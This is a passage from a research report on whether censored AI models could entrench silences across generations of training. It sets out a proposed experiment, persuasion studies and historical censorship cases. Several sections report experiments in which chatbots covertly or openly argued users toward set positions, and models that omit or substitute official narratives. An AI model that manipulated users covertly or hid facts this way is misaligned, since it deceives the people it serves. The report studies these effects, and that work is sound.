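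In the chain that ended at 13.5, the model lost much of its ability. Its score on MMLU, a general test with four options per question, fell from 42 to 25 percent, which is what guessing would produce. It also became worse at identifying professions. Its bias may therefore have shrunk because it could no longer tell people apart, rather than because it recovered.

Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear. They cite steadily improving perplexity as part of their evidence, but they measured it on each round's own training text, and a model can often predict its own writing easily. MMLU scores also fell to 32 percent in the chain with completed biographies and to 35 percent in the human-only control, so most of the decline in the first chain probably came from repeated training on a narrow subject.

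### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have followed a censored model through several generations. Naseh and colleagues studied censorship for a single step. The longer experiments covered labels, toxicity, gender and party politics, but not slant introduced by a censor. An experiment to fill this gap would start with a censored teacher, mix its answers with human text as real developers do, and continue after the censorship has stopped.

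The researchers would need to control the historical record. They could invent 800 local events, write between one and 1,000 accounts of each, and add them to an open pretraining corpus. They would then train the first model to censor a random half of the events. Because the choice is random, ordinary forgetting should affect both halves equally, so any lasting difference would come from the censorship. A smaller set of real events could show whether the results hold beyond invented ones.

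Refusal, omission and substitution would need separate chains because they affect a corpus differently. In each generation, the current model would answer questions on many subjects, and the researchers would apply the filters developers normally use, including removing refusals. They would then add the remaining answers and new human text to the old data. Model-written shares of 10, 25 and 50 percent would cover current estimates for the web and allow for future increases. The censored share of the text on each event should also vary, from a few percent to more than 80 percent.

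Each new model would have to start without any knowledge of the events. If every generation restarted from a model already trained on accounts of them, that model would keep reintroducing the facts, much as OPT-125m reintroduced rare words in Le's test. The experiment would therefore have to train small models from scratch, or at least start from a checkpoint saved before the accounts entered the corpus.

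Several versions of the chain would separate the possible causes:

| Version | What the researchers do | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Censored once | Censor only the first model | Whether the silence outlasts the censor |
| Censored every time | Give every model the same political post-training | How much of a lasting silence comes from repeated censorship |
| Never censored | Mix in model text without any censorship | How many facts the loop loses by chance |
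| Human text only | Train just as much, with no model text | What repeated training does by itself |
| Unrelated text | Have the censored model write only maths and code | Whether censorship can pass subliminally |
| Late evidence | Add accurate documents in generation six | Whether the silence resists correction |

The version with unrelated text needs different students, ones that already know about the events, so that there is something to suppress. Half of them should start from the same parameters as the teacher and half from different ones.

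To judge the effect of the late evidence, the researchers would also need a comparison model trained on the same new documents but with no censored text in its corpus. If the two models learned equally well from the documents, the earlier silence would not be epistemic lock-in, however long it had lasted.

The main measure would be the share of key facts that a model states about each event, with refusals and official claims counted separately. The researchers could also measure how much an accurate account surprises the model, which would help to distinguish suppressed from missing information, and count the accounts still in the corpus. They would then calculate:

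gap = facts stated about uncensored events − facts stated about censored events

persistence = gap in the next generation / gap in this one

If the gap is 60 percentage points in the first student, a persistence of 0.5 would shrink it to under 4 points four generations later, while a persistence of 0.95 would leave it at 49 points. A value above 1 would mean the loop was making the silence worse. The researchers should report both parts of the gap, because the gap would also shrink if the models forgot the uncensored events.

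With 400 events in each half and a yes or no for each, the standard error of the gap would be at most about 3.5 percentage points. But all the events in a chain share the same models, so the researchers would have to repeat each chain several times. Kovač and colleagues ran 1,600 chains of 20 generations for one part of their study, although fine-tuning their models took much less computing power than training new ones would. Larger models also retain more rare facts, so results from small models might overstate the danger.

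A cheaper first step would be to continue the Taiwan test. The student that learned from 30 censored examples could write 1,000 training examples for the next model, and so on for five generations. The result would depend heavily on how the researchers chose the questions. If they kept 30 questions about Taiwan in every round, the censorship would probably persist. If they drew 1,000 questions at random from a collection in which one in 10,000 was about Taiwan, the next training set would have only about a 10 percent chance of including even one, and the censorship would probably stop being passed on after a single generation.

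## How people carry model outputs into public discourse

In the experiments on chains of models, researchers passed each model's text directly to the next, but on the web, people decide which answers to repeat. A chatbot can influence what they believe, what they write and what they think to ask, and each can happen without the others. A student can paste an official account of 1989 into an essay without believing it, and the essay still adds the account to the web, while another student may believe the account and never write about it. Someone who has never heard of a local protest won't ask about it, so even an uncensored model is unlikely to mention it.

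### What people believe

A single conversation with a chatbot can change political opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had British adults discuss a political issue with a chatbot that argued for a set position. Conversation was more persuasive than a written message, by 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5. The reported differences in percentage points imply that a conversation moved opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale and a message by about 7. The effect of messages matters more for the feedback loop, because people who find a copied answer online read it as ordinary text.

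Other experiments found that just reading AI output can shift people's attitudes. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, reported changes in attitudes to policies such as a carbon tax across three experiments with 4,829 people. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results. Those who saw an AI summary moved towards its position, more so when it was at the top of the page.

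Much of the effect wears off. A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of it remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that 14 percent of the AI's effect remained among 2,782 people contacted again after 5 to 10 months.

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss or read about a political subject, which they may rarely do otherwise. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during more ordinary use. They built a chatbot service and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation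 in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open argument |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered the subject. Its remarks were typically 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open argument. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings encountered more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their opinions shifted no more, which suggests that rarity was not the only reason for the weak effect.

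An earlier test in the same study is a better comparison for political censorship than this covert campaign, because censorship affects an answer only when a user raises the subject. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a balanced account and others a favourable one. The favourable account moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A slanted answer can therefore noticeably change people's opinions when they ask about a subject, even if the chatbot does not argue openly.

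People do not often ask models about politics, though. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which 5.75 percent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Conversations about any one suppressed event must be far rarer.

All these chatbots argued for a position, so the results are relevant to substitution, where a model gives the state-approved narrative, but they do not show what happens when a model refuses to answer or omits facts. A reader who knew nothing about a protest may still know nothing after reading an evasive answer. A survey would find no change in belief, even though the answer had failed to inform the reader.

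### What people write

Hundreds of millions of people use AI to draft or revise text, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026). Model outputs can enter public writing more directly this way than by persuading people.

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on the writers themselves in two experiments with 2,582 participants. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in schools. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests and could add them to the essay by pressing a key. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that people with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on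 a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggestions. Another group read a list of the same arguments before writing, and their opinions shifted less than those of people with the assistant.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's position, this time with suggestions from GPT-4. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". The researchers measured the shift only soon after the writing task, so nobody knows how long it lasted.

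*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw. Although the study was not designed to establish cause and effect, it suggests how omission could affect an honest writer. Someone drafting an essay about a county's history might check every suggestion, find them all accurate, and leave out a protest because none of them mentioned it.

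A developer would probably treat that essay as human writing. A detector of AI text has little to detect if the person wrote the sentences and the assistant only influenced which subjects they chose. Taori and Hashimoto's limit on bias requires new human text to keep its original proportions, and it may not if many people write with slanted assistants.

### What people think to ask

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, studied whether people look for suppressed information once they can reach it. From late 2015 they followed about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing for 18 months. Some 331 already had a tool for getting past the Great Firewall. The researchers assigned the others to groups at random, and Chen and Yang's 2018 draft gives the details:

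- 313 students received free access to a fast, reliable tool for reaching blocked sites.
- 650 students received the same access and four months of encouragement to read foreign news.
- 513 students received no access. Most of them saw the same encouragement, to check whether it had an effect by itself.

Free access changed little. Only 55 percent of students in the access-only group activated the tool, while 86 percent of students who won a free video subscription activated the subscription within a week. Fewer than 5 percent of active users in the access-only group regularly read foreign news sites. The active users did spend time on Google, YouTube and other blocked sites, so the tool was not too difficult to use.

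The encouragement had two stages. For two months, newsletters told students about blocked news sites and explained that these often reported events differently from Chinese media. Students hardly responded. For the next two months, they could earn $2.50 for correctly answering each of four quizzes. The answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*, and students who had activated the tool then spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the site. Many kept reading after the payments stopped, and they read more when the site carried more news that Chinese outlets had not covered. At the end of the experiment, about 23 percent of the encouraged students paid to renew their access.

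Reading foreign news also affected what students knew and thought. They were 42.4 percent more likely to know about protests such as the 2014 Umbrella Movement in Hong Kong, and their trust in the Chinese government was 21.3 percent lower, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford University research centre. Access and encouragement moved the median student from the 47th to the 55th percentile on a combined ranking of knowledge, attitudes and plans.

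Chen and Yang conclude that demand was low at first because students underestimated the value of uncensored news, which they learned only by reading it. Telling them that foreign news sites existed was not enough to raise demand. Fear does not explain the low demand very well, because payments of a few dollars were enough to raise it, and most students used the tool at least once to view pornography even though they knew it logged their browsing. People who don't know what is missing have little reason to look for it, and Yang adds in the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019) that these students had grown up with a blocked internet.

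In this way, censorship can reduce demand for the information it hides. An uncensored chatbot may resemble the free tool because it makes facts available to people who may never ask for them. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot can also volunteer information. A student who asks about a county's economy might learn about its land protests without knowing to ask. But if the chatbot leaves the protests out, nothing in the answer prompts the student to ask about them.

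A refusal may have the opposite effect. Some students in the experiment spent significantly more time reading *The Economist* after they noticed, in April 2016, that China had blocked it over its coverage of the country's leaders. By analogy, a chatbot's refusal to discuss a subject at least shows the user that there is something to find. China's registration tests may therefore make censorship more effective by pushing developers from refusal towards omission.

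The students who had access but no encouragement nearly met one test for epistemic lock-in, because contrary evidence was available and made almost no difference. But four small payments changed the reading habits of many other students. The students' lack of interest was therefore persistent but easy to reverse, at least at elite universities, where students may be more curious than most people.

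### When people and an AI learn from each other

*The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Qiu and colleagues, presents a mathematical model in which people and an AI learn from each other, and each side treats the other's beliefs as independent evidence.

Suppose 100 people and an AI are estimating how many people attended a protest. In every round, each of them makes a new observation with some random error. Each has a private estimate, which is the average of their own observations, and a combined belief, which also accounts for what others report. The people see only the AI's combined belief, and the AI sees only the people's combined beliefs.

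The error is double counting. Suppose a woman tells the AI that about 5,000 people attended an event. The AI includes her estimate in its own, and she takes its answer as confirmation. She then reports the same figure with more confidence, and the AI counts it again.

Confidence in the model is the amount of evidence a participant claims to have, measured here in observations. It changes as follows:

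person's confidence = own observations + *λ*₂ × (AI's confidence in the last round)

AI's confidence = own observations + (*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × (a person's confidence in the last round)

*N* is the number of participants, including the AI. *λ*₁ is the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and *λ*₂ is the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means that a participant trusts a reported belief as much as their own, and a weight of 0.1 means that they count it as a tenth of the evidence claimed. Confidence that goes from a person to the AI and back is multiplied by:

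(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂

Old evidence counts for less each time it goes around if the result is below 1, and for more if it is above 1. With 100 people and one AI, *N* is 101, so the threshold is 100 × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ = 1. The people and the AI reach it if they give each other a weight of 0.1.

| Round | A person's own observations | Confidence if both weights are 0.05 | Confidence if both weights are 0.2 |
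|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 35 |
| 10 | 10 | 13 | 1,019 |
| 20 | 20 | 27 | About 1,050,000 |

By round 20, the whole group has made only 2,020 observations, but with weights of 0.2, each person claims to have more than a million. Each person makes one new observation per round while their confidence roughly doubles, so new observations soon have almost no influence. The earliest observations have gone around the loop most often, so in this example the first three rounds supply more than 80 percent of the weight in the final belief, however long the process continues.

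The main theorem contains a misprint that changes its meaning. In the printed version, private estimates never settle on the true value above the threshold, but the proof in the appendix is about combined beliefs, and the result makes sense only for them. A private estimate is an average of independent observations, so it approaches the truth whatever the AI reports. A person in this model could have an accurate private estimate and still hold a false belief, because she gives much more weight to what she has heard repeatedly.

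"False" can also mean only slightly wrong. The theorem shows that the final belief will not equal the true value, but not how large the difference will be. In the example with weights of 0.2, the first few rounds already include hundreds of observations whose independent errors largely cancel out, so the typical final error is less than a tenth of that in one observation. The group would be far too confident but close to the truth. For the group to be seriously wrong, the early evidence would have to be wrong in the same direction for most people.

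The threshold also depends on how trust changes with the size of the group. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each member of a large group less weight. If the AI gave each of the 100 people a weight of 0.01, so that their weights added up to 1, lock-in would require *λ*₂ to exceed 1, which means people would have to trust the AI's belief more than their own.

Nobody has measured these weights for political questions, but an experiment on a simpler task shows that people sometimes defer to a biased AI. In Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad. They then saw a biased algorithm's answer and changed their own in about 33 percent of the trials where the two disagreed. People may defer less to a chatbot on politics, because faces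 are hard to judge at a glance and the participants knew only that the algorithm had been trained for the task.

### Simulations and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process in ordinary language. They used GPT-4.1-Nano to play 100 people with different opinions and an "authority" that the people believed to be an expert. The authority learned only from the people's opinions. The researchers ran the simulation on four subjects, including whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had damaged her legacy by not retiring earlier. Opinions varied at first, but on all four subjects they converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

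The instructions may have caused much of this. The researchers told the simulated people to take an unambiguous position in fewer than ten words and not to call the issue complex. They also told the authority to choose one existing opinion instead of describing the range. No new evidence arrived during the simulation, so it could not test whether the shared opinion would resist correction. The researchers call the simulations simplified and say future ones should include new evidence.

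The researchers looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations from 167,062 people over a year. They extracted the concepts in the users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They counted a set of messages as more diverse if its concepts were spread further across the tree. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

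If people and models reinforce each other's ideas, diversity might fall over time, and fall faster after a company replaces a model with one trained on newer human text. The results were mixed:

| Test | Result for moral, political and religious concepts |
|---|---|
| Trend over the year, GPT-4 | Diversity fell |
| Trend over the year, GPT-3.5 | Diversity rose |
| Change in the trend after three model updates (one of GPT-4, two of GPT-3.5) | Downward after all three |
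| Change among the heaviest users, after controlling for time and other factors | Downward, but not statistically significant |

Other measures gave mixed results. When the researchers included every subject, the diversity of GPT-3.5 messages fell instead of rising. After the later GPT-3.5 update, four of the six measures did not change significantly, and one of those four rose. Among the heaviest users, all six measures fell, but only two of the declines were significant.

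A sudden change on the day of an update is better evidence than a gradual trend, because most other influences on users change slowly. But Qiu and colleagues say they could not rule out every other cause and don't know why diversity dropped. They describe the evidence as preliminary and call for randomised experiments. They also suggest that diversity may sometimes rise because people discover more uses for a chatbot.

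The analysis measured the range of subjects people mentioned, not whether their beliefs were true, so even a clear decline in that range would not establish lock-in. A user who switches from asking about religion to asking about tax law has not necessarily adopted a false belief.

### What a censor would change

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* does not model a censor. It assumes that everyone's observations are accurate on average and that the AI learns freely from everyone. Developers who censor a model may break the loop, because they fix its answer whatever users say. On a censored subject, *λ*₁ is zero, so the quantity that must exceed 1 for lock-in is also zero.

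A fixed answer can still mislead people for as long as the model gives it. Suppose the official figure for the protest is 500, the true figure is 5,000, and a woman treats every repetition of the official figure as new evidence worth half of one of her own observations. Her belief will settle at 3,500, a third of the way from the truth to the official figure. If she realises that the AI is only repeating itself, the answer will affect her belief less and less as she collects her own evidence. In both cases, the censor maintains the slant, so this is not epistemic lock-in.

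Partial censorship is more dangerous in this model. In a partially censored version of the group of 101, the AI still learns from people, but its own observations always give the official figure. The people's observations remain accurate on average.

| | Both weights 0.05 | Both weights 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| How far beliefs move towards the official figure | About 5% of the way | About 10% of the way |
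| The same, if the AI treats each official figure as ten observations | About a third of the way | About half of the way |
| What happens if the censorship ends after ten rounds | The slant fades as new evidence arrives | The slant remains |

With the higher weights, the official figure persists in the loop after the censor stops, and accurate observations no longer correct it. That would meet all three tests for epistemic lock-in. But these numbers come from applying the model's equations to a hypothetical case, and they depend on people never noticing that they are counting the same evidence repeatedly.

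The example is also optimistic in assuming that 100 people saw the protest themselves. Most people learn about distant or historical events from news reports and school lessons. If censors have shaped those too, people's errors all point in the same direction and do not cancel out. Private estimates would then settle on the wrong figure even without an AI.

### Distrust, warnings and rival sources

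In the equations, distrust lowers *λ*₂ and can bring the loop below the threshold. Experiments suggest that distrust weakens a chatbot's influence, but not by much. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. After a short conversation with GPT-4.1, their agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale. Among people who had first read a strong warning that the model was biased against their party, it fell by 0.86 points, 28 percent less.

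The warning made people argue with the chatbot more, but the chatbot kept most of its influence. The chatbot was presenting the consensus among economists, so the warning also helped preserve a mistaken belief. Distrust can therefore help a censor. A Chinese reader who has heard that American chatbots are hostile to China might discount an accurate account of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warning people about their writing assistant's bias did not reduce its influence. One possible reason is that warnings work better when they tell people which side a model favours. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a notice that mentioned bias without naming a party weakened persuasion less than notices that named one. This explanation is tentative because the experiments also involved different tasks.

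People can be persuaded even when they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. In the study by Velez and colleagues, participants rated the openly argumentative chatbot as far more biased than one that discussed an unrelated topic, yet it changed their opinions about ten times as much as the covert one. The covert campaign made users slightly less willing to recommend the service or keep using it, which could discourage a company from running such a campaign if its customers can easily switch to another chatbot. This deterrent is weaker where every available chatbot must follow the same political rules.

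People who distrust one source may still not look for another. Before Chen and Yang's experiment began, about 69 percent of the students said they did not completely trust China's central government. The researchers also asked some students in a way that concealed individual answers and got almost the same result, so the students were probably not hiding their views. Yet almost none of those who received only free access used it to read foreign news.

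Once some people start reading a rival source, others can learn from them. If an encouraged student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculate that this effect is too small for the news to spread through the student population when only a minority have access and few of them are interested. They estimate that if every student received both access and encouragement, enough would read the news to inform the whole student population.

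Prior knowledge also offers some protection. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* tested how slanted answers affected opinions on ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The slant strongly affected opinions, but less so among people who already knew about the system. People who trusted AI more were also less susceptible, so greater trust in AI does not necessarily mean greater vulnerability.

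When the press reports that a chatbot won't discuss Tiananmen Square, most readers have already heard of the event, and they don't learn from the report which county protests the chatbot leaves out.

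## What happened under earlier media capture and censorship

Governments and churches have long controlled what people could read, and many of those controls have ended. Researchers can therefore check whether silences and false beliefs continued after the censorship stopped, which nobody can yet do for AI. In some cases the news changed within days. In others, people kept their beliefs for half a century, or scholars never wrote books that they would have written without censorship.

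### The price of silencing every outlet

Media capture occurs when a government or other interest controls nominally independent news outlets through ownership, money or pressure. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* (Besley and Prat, 2006) uses a mathematical model to work out when a government can afford to capture the media. In the model, news outlets may obtain proof that the politician in power is bad, and the politician can pay them to hide it. Voters then decide whether to keep the politician, knowing only what the outlets have published.

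Suppose five newspapers have the same proof against a politician, and the story is worth $10 million in sales and advertising, shared equally among the papers that print it. To silence all five, the politician must pay each one as if it were the only paper with the story, because any paper could earn the whole $10 million by printing it while the other four stayed silent. Paying each paper $2 million, its share if all five printed the story, would not be enough.

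Legal limits and the risk of prosecution can also make it expensive to get money to an outlet. If *n* is the number of outlets, *a* is the value of the story's audience and *τ* is what the politician spends to deliver one dollar, then:

cost of complete silence = *n* × *τ* × *a*

The government captures the media if this cost is no higher than the value of staying in office. If staying in office is worth $100 million and *τ* is 2, the politician can afford to silence five papers but not six. If one company owned all five, the politician would have to replace the $10 million only once, at a cost of $20 million.

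In an extended version of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on reporting. A few good outlets find most of the evidence, and the government needs to pay only those. A country could therefore have hundreds of outlets but little protection against capture if few of them did their own reporting.

Besley and Prat also compared 88 countries. National leaders had been in office for an average of 12.4 years where the state owned a large share of the main newspapers, and 5.2 years elsewhere. Besley and Prat say this comparison can't establish cause, and leaders who stay longer have more time to take over newspapers.

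The model covers only the suppression of true news, since its outlets cannot invent stories, and it assumes that one published report informs every voter. It also ends at the election, so it explains when a government can silence the media but not how long the effects last.

### The bribe records from Peru

Vladimiro Montesinos, the secret-police chief under Peru's President Alberto Fujimori, bribed judges, politicians and media owners, and documented the bribes with receipts, signed contracts and videotapes. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare the bribes he paid between 1998 and 2000.

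| Who received the bribes | Approximate total per month | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | Less than $300,000 | Enough for a majority in Congress |
| Judges | $250,000, partly a guess | Enough to decide the cases that mattered |
| Television channels | More than $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

The last column fits Besley and Prat's argument. Montesinos could choose among 69 opposition members of Congress and bought 17, so none of them could demand much. But any popular channel he left out could broadcast what the others were hiding. Channel 4, which had the most viewers, received $1.5 million a month. Channel 2 received $500,000 under a written contract that let him review each day's news before it aired.

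Television owners were also richer than judges, which may explain part of the difference in their bribes. McMillan and Zoido doubt that wealth explains all of it, because the channels were deep in debt and needed money. Using force instead of bribes could also provoke a backlash. After Channel 2's earlier owner, Baruch Ivcher, allowed critical reports, the government stripped him of his citizenship and a judge gave control of the channel to more obedient shareholders. These actions led to demonstrations in Lima and a condemnation by the US House of Representatives.

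Montesinos never bribed Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of viewers. Its owners, who also published the newspaper *El Comercio*, may have valued their reputation too highly to take a bribe, or he may have thought the channel too small to matter. In September 2000 an opposition politician obtained a tape of Montesinos paying a congressman to change sides. Channel N showed it repeatedly, the channels he had bribed began showing it too, and the government soon fell.

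The captured channels had stayed silent because of payments and threats, and they changed course within days once these no longer worked. But Channel N could not have caused this change alone, because someone first had to get the tape out of Montesinos's office.

### Hungary after Orbán

In Hungary, a more recent case, media capture did not keep voters from removing the government. The country fell from 23rd to 74th place in the Reporters Without Borders press freedom index during Viktor Orbán's 16 years in power, according to The Star's *Orban's media empire crumbles after Hungary election defeat* (2026). His government denied putting pressure on the media. Péter Magyar's Tisza party beat him in a landslide on 12 April 2026.

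Some outlets changed almost at once. TV2, the most popular television channel, dismissed its news director and took its main news programme off the air. The channel's owner, a businessman who supported Orbán, blamed the "erosion of its brand" for the changes. At the state news agency MTI, more than 90 journalists signed a letter against direct censorship, as the International Press Institute's *Tisza's victory offers historic opportunity for media freedom reform in Hungary* reports.

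Ownership, laws and working habits are taking longer to change. Than and Komuves (2026) reported in *Hungary's Magyar vows to suspend state news broadcasts pending press freedom reform* that the new leader had promised to halt state news until it was free of political control. The International Press Institute expected the promise to be an early test of whether the government could dismantle the system by legal and democratic means. In June, Tisza submitted a bill to reform public media, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Orbán's media empire faces shake-up as new Hungary's PM pushes reforms* (2026). 112.ua's *Hungary's Public Broadcasting Reform Takes Shape* reports that the bill would break up the state broadcasting group and make MTI independent again.

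In July 2026, the Committee to Protect Journalists called Hungary's first media reforms promising but asked for protection that later governments could not easily undo (*Hungary's initial media reforms are promising but lasting safeguards still needed*). Fengler argues in *Hungary after Orbán* (2026) that Orbán's restructuring of the media still has an effect. A veteran journalist told the Columbia Journalism Review, in *Hungary Got a Fresh Start. Will Its Media?*, that a whole generation of his colleagues had never known a two-way exchange between government and press. The new government can repeal laws quickly, but those journalists will need practice at such exchanges.

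### Attitudes that outlived the regime

The Peruvian and Hungarian cases concern what outlets published. To find out whether media control has a lasting effect on beliefs, researchers have to survey people long after it ends.

In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) used the German General Social Survey, which asked people in 1996 and 2006 about their attitudes to Jews, including whether Jews exploited their status as victims for financial gain. The sample contained 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities, according to The Durango Herald. Those born in the 1930s, many of whom had attended school under the Nazis, held the most extreme anti-Semitic views.

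People born earlier were older but less anti-Semitic, so old age alone does not explain this result. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schooling probably had more effect than radio or cinema, and that it worked best where it could build on existing prejudice. But children born in the 1930s also grew up during the war and its aftermath, which could have affected them in other ways. The sample averages only about 20 people per town, so comparisons between individual places are imprecise.

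These Germans had lived for decades with a free press and extensive public evidence about Nazi crimes. Their beliefs pass two of the tests for epistemic lock-in because they persisted and the available evidence did not correct them. The study does not show that a feedback loop sustained them. People born after the war were less anti-Semitic, so the indoctrinated generation did not fully pass on its views.

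Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth (2021), in *The Long Run Effects of Religious Persecution*, looked for effects over centuries. The Spanish Inquisition, which lasted from 1478 to 1834, tried people for departing from Catholic doctrine, often after neighbours or relatives had secretly denounced them. More than a quarter of the trials concerned things people had said or written. The researchers collected records of 67,521 trials and matched most of them to modern municipalities. They measured the Inquisition's intensity in each place as:

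intensity = years with at least one trial / years with surviving records

They then compared the Inquisition's intensity with present-day surveys, census data and income, estimated from the brightness of lights at night. Where the Inquisition had been more active, people now have lower incomes, less education and less trust in others, and go to church more often. Median income per head was €19,450 in places with no recorded trials and under €18,000 in places with trials in more than three years out of four.

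The differences in education and trust are small in most places. Moving from no trials to trials in half of all years would lower the share of people with at least a high-school education by 2.7 percentage points. But one standard deviation of intensity is only 0.058, or trials in about one year in 17, which implies a difference of about 0.3 points. The same increase lowers trust by no more than 0.05 standard deviations.

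Poor or pious towns might have attracted inquisitors. The researchers used the presence of a hospital in the early modern period as a sign of wealth, and found that the Inquisition had been more active in towns that had one. Controlling for hospitals reduced the estimated effect on income by a third and on church attendance by about half. Places that the Inquisition later targeted more heavily also had fewer famous religious figures before 1480.

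Missing records are another problem. About half of the municipalities have no recorded trials, and in regions with poor archives nobody can tell whether there was no persecution or the records didn't survive. Neighbouring towns also resemble one another for many reasons, which can make this kind of study look more precise than it is. The education result weakened when the researchers corrected for this. They acknowledge that they cannot strictly establish cause.

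The study is also limited evidence about censorship because it compares places with more and fewer trials. The Inquisition banned books throughout Spain, so a comparison between Spanish towns cannot measure most of the effect of those bans. Low trust may persist because parents teach their children to be careful with strangers, even if no one still believes what the inquisitors wanted people to believe.

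### Scholarship that nobody produced

Censorship can also leave a gap without changing anyone's beliefs, if people stop studying or writing about a subject. In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) studied scholars at Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. They counted each scholar's editions in modern library catalogues and checked whether the scholar appeared in the Index, the Catholic Church's list of forbidden books, first issued in 1559.

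At first, the Church mostly censored the leading authors, including Galileo and Giordano Bruno. The gap between censored and other authors later narrowed, and the share of authors censored fell from 11 to 5 percent. Blasutto and de la Croix argue that this happened because talented people had moved to safer subjects, rather than because the Church had relaxed. Michelangelo Ricci, for example, gave up mathematics and became an authority on Church law.

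To estimate the total effect, they built a model in which every generation lasts 70 years and produces two kinds of book, compliant and "revolutionary". Authors learn from the books they find, and printers choose the kind that offers them the better manuscripts. A kind of book that is already common has two advantages: readers find more copies to learn from, and it has more good work to build on. The ratio of revolutionary to compliant books therefore changes like this:

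next ratio = (1 − *β*) × (present ratio)²

*β* is the share of revolutionary books that the Church removes, which the researchers estimate at 18 percent. Without censorship, revolutionary books gain ground if they start above 50 percent and lose ground if they start below it. With 18 percent censorship, they need to start above 55 percent to gain ground. The researchers estimate that Italy started at about 51.5 percent, between these two thresholds, so fairly mild censorship was enough to reverse the trend.

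| Generations after censorship began | Revolutionary share with no censorship | With 18% censorship throughout | With 18% censorship for one generation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 53% | 48% | 48% |
| 2 | 56% | 41% | 46% |
| 3 | 62% | 29% | 42% |

The last column applies their equation to a case they did not simulate, in which the Church stops censoring. The share of revolutionary books keeps falling, because they have become the less common kind and attract fewer authors and printers. In the simple equation for AI training on filtered text, by contrast, an account's average share stops falling when the filter stops.

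Blasutto and de la Croix conclude that without censorship, the average logarithm of publications per Italian scholar would have been 43 percent higher by 1680–1750. This average would have been 6.0 instead of 4.2, which means about six times as many editions for a typical scholar. About half of the effect came from people moving to compliant work and half from the loss of books. In alternative versions of the model, the 43 percent figure ranged from 27 to 59 percent.

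These figures depend heavily on the model. Nobody observed the share of revolutionary books directly, and a slightly lower starting share would have led to decline even without censorship. In the model, no foreign books enter Italy, but real scholars could obtain some. Trade, plague and falling incomes also hurt Italian universities. The researchers estimate that constant incomes would have raised the final figure by only 12 percent, but they had to assume that income matters only through the number of books people can buy.

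China's Qing emperors persecuted scholars for what they wrote or what officials suspected them of thinking. *The Literary Inquisition* (Koyama and Xue, 2015) examined 88 such cases between 1660 and 1840, comparing the victims' home areas with similar areas before and after each case. Persecution lowered the number of officials who later qualified through the imperial examinations by about a quarter of a standard deviation per decade in the victim's home prefecture and nearly half of one in the home province.

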